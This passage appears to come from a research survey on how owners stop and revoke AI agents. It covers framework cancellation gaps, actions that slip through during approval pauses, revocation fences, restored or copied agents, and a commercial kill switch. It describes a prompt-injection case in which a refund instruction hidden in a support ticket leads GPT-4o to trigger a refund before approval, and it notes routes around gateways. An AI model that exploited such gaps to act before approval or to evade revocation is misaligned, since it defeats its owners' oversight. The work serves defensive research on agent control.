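| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, but before the framework reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

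Agents act through tools, which are pieces of code that might send an email or switch on a lamp. A framework may run a slow tool on a separate thread, a part of the program that continues by itself. After the owner cancels, the framework reports that the run has ended, but the thread keeps going and the email still goes out. Khan found that in three of the Python frameworks, the same tool stopped properly if its developer had made it interruptible. The person cancelling usually can't tell whether the running tool can be interrupted. OpenAI's framework avoids part of the problem by not letting developers set a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt.

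Approval requests have a different weakness. If an agent plans two actions for the same step and only one needs approval, the framework pauses that one and carries out the other, so a person who then rejects the plan is too late to stop the second action. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval did.

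Khan then had four language models plan the actions, running each one 300 times across three tasks likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, two models mostly acted one step at a time, and none of the 71 batches combined a harmless lookup with an action needing approval. The problem may be rare in ordinary work, but an attacker can provoke it. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced the dangerous plan in 95 of 100 runs, and the refund went through during the pause every time.

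Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds actions until a person decides and refuses any from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the same 1,200 runs let an action through early, and each check took about a millisecond. SoundGate works only if the agent has no other way to act. It can control network traffic, but an agent with direct access to a lock's radio could go around it. Airlock depends on the same condition.

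A stop also has to reach any helper agents. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a stop should do in a harness, the program that runs a model and its tools. In the tests, no new tool started after an accepted stop, open approval requests closed, and helpers stopped and reported who had stopped them. But one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. Also, when a stop closed an approval request, the harness sent the model the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody had refused the action. This could mislead an agent that resumes work later.

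### When a revocation is complete

A framework can stop only the programs it controls, so it can't stop a job already waiting in another company's queue. For long-running agents, Zhu and Wang propose two steps, a cut and a fence. They give each grant of authority a version number. The cut retires the current number, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. The fence is a check at each service that carries out actions, and it refuses any action still using the retired number.

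Jobs scheduled before the cut can still take effect at a service until its fence is in place. In Zhu and Wang's tests, neither cancellation nor a cut alone stopped an action that was already scheduled, but the fence did. The fence still worked after a restart, and when a second program was using old records.

The owner then needs evidence that no work remains. Two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them, so Zhu and Wang also require an account of every message sent between services. Their system judges the revocation complete if all the evidence is there, incomplete if some work is known to remain, and indeterminate if evidence is missing. It never changes an indeterminate verdict to complete just because time has passed.

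The system gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 altered versions of the records. These tests ran locally with harmless stand-ins for real services. They support the logic of the design, but a real provider might not offer the necessary fence or evidence.

VERA's rule determines which agents may continue, but shared tasks that those agents have already started need a separate decision. In the household example, C, which keeps its authority when A withdraws, may still be working on a task it began under A's permission. Zhu and Wang let such a task continue only if B's permission alone covers it and the system authorises exactly the same operation again. Without these checks, C could go on using A's withdrawn authority.

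In their study of tool gateways, Liu and colleagues follow a revocation through six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system places it in a queue for sending.
3. A receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

One study compared three ways of deciding whether a revocation was complete, using eight scenarios. The revocation was complete in only one of them. Checking only through stage 4 gave the wrong answer in seven scenarios, and checking through stage 5 gave the wrong answer in five. For example, some gateways had confirmed the order only after letting a forbidden action through. Checking all six stages gave no wrong answers. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose these mistakes, so the numbers are not error rates for real systems.

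Complete revocation does not undo an agent's earlier actions. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude reversing them, though for physical devices this can matter more than stopping the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. In another scenario, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The child could not use a remote revocation system, but anyone could use a physical switch on the oven.

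### Copies and restored versions

Restoring an earlier copy of an agent to remove corrupted memory can also bring back permissions that its owner has since revoked. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by giving every copy, replacement and restored version a new identity, so a restored agent gets back its old software without its old authority.

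Copying causes a similar problem with spending limits. If an agent that may spend 100 units makes two copies with the same limit, the pair can spend 200. In Zhu and Wang's design, a central record divides the unspent amount between the copies. It also lists all of each agent's ancestors. When the owner revokes an agent, its descendants lose any authority that came from it, even if they are offline and have stored an old permission. The system refuses them the next time they try to act.

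Zhu and Wang checked 32 decisions in each of two software arrangements, and all 64 results were as expected. Every action has to pass a check against the central record, so the system blocks all actions if it loses its connection to that record.

### A commercial kill switch

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released AI Kill Switch, which its announcement describes as "quick control over AI model access" and as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents (CrowdStrike, 2026). EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) explains that it blocks an agent's access to its models at a gateway, a server that passes the agent's requests to them. The models keep running for other users. CrowdStrike also planned to let customers terminate agents on the computers where they run, but gave no date.

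On a later page about its autumn release, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the kill switch as already terminating agents on the computer and preventing them from running again, but warns that the page may include unreleased features. The press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) describes this function in the future tense. It is therefore unclear whether customers can use the function yet.

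Blocking the gateway should work well against an agent that needs a hosted model for every decision. HearthNet's agents call a model for each message, so they could not plan anything new without one. However, the blocked agent's credentials would remain valid, and jobs it had already queued could still run. Agents to which it had given work might also reach their models by a different route.

If the model runs on the device, the agent sends no requests through the gateway, so blocking the agent there has no effect. For example, a home might run an open model such as Qwen 3.8 27B on its own computer. The owner would then need to stop the agent's program, cancel its credentials at every device it controls, or turn off the computer.

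CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which monitors a computer, could eventually do the first of these. According to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*, the sensor lists the agents on Windows and macOS computers, and administrators can block any they have not approved. In HearthNet, this might cover the Mac mini but not the agent on the Android phone. An order to terminate an agent also could not reach the computer while it was offline.

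Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted by Slashdot, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Kaushik adds that it may fail if an attacker has compromised the security software. This is a particular concern on devices that an attacker can physically reach.

### Small devices and slow links

None of these studies reports a test on battery-powered hardware or a slow radio link. Liu and colleagues tested VERA as a Python prototype and tested the gateways mainly on 16 cloud servers. Zhu and Wang used local programs, and Khan tested frameworks made for ordinary computers. CrowdStrike's product is for company computers and cloud services.

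The TelosB figures allow a rough estimate of what VERA would need on a sensor node. Evidence about 2,000 agents contains at least one signature for almost every agent. At 64 bytes each, the signatures alone would take 128 KB, or 1,600 secured 802.15.4 frames. Verifying them would use at least 38 J, more than two-thirds of the node's daily energy. For ten agents, the signatures would fit into eight frames and verification would use about 0.2 J, which the node could manage occasionally. A larger system would have to check the evidence on a mains-powered computer and send the small devices a short command.

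Revocation could also take too many messages. In a model of 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues blocked the normal delivery route to 20% of them. Sending each order directly and repairing missed deliveries by another route took eight messages per gateway and let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls at each. Having the gateways check a shared log took six messages per gateway but let through an average of 50.5 calls. If all eight messages went to a device on The Things Network, they would use most of the ten it may receive per day.

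Zhu and Wang's fence would need very little memory on a lamp or lock, which only has to store the lowest version number it still accepts. Getting confirmation from every device is harder. If an agent could command 10,000 devices, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of being unreachable, the chance of hearing from all of them would be only about 0.005%, so the verdict would almost always be indeterminate. Zhu and Wang also accept an enforced expiry time as evidence, so credentials that lapse without a heartbeat could supply the missing evidence for devices that never reply, as long as those devices have clocks that an attacker cannot hold back.
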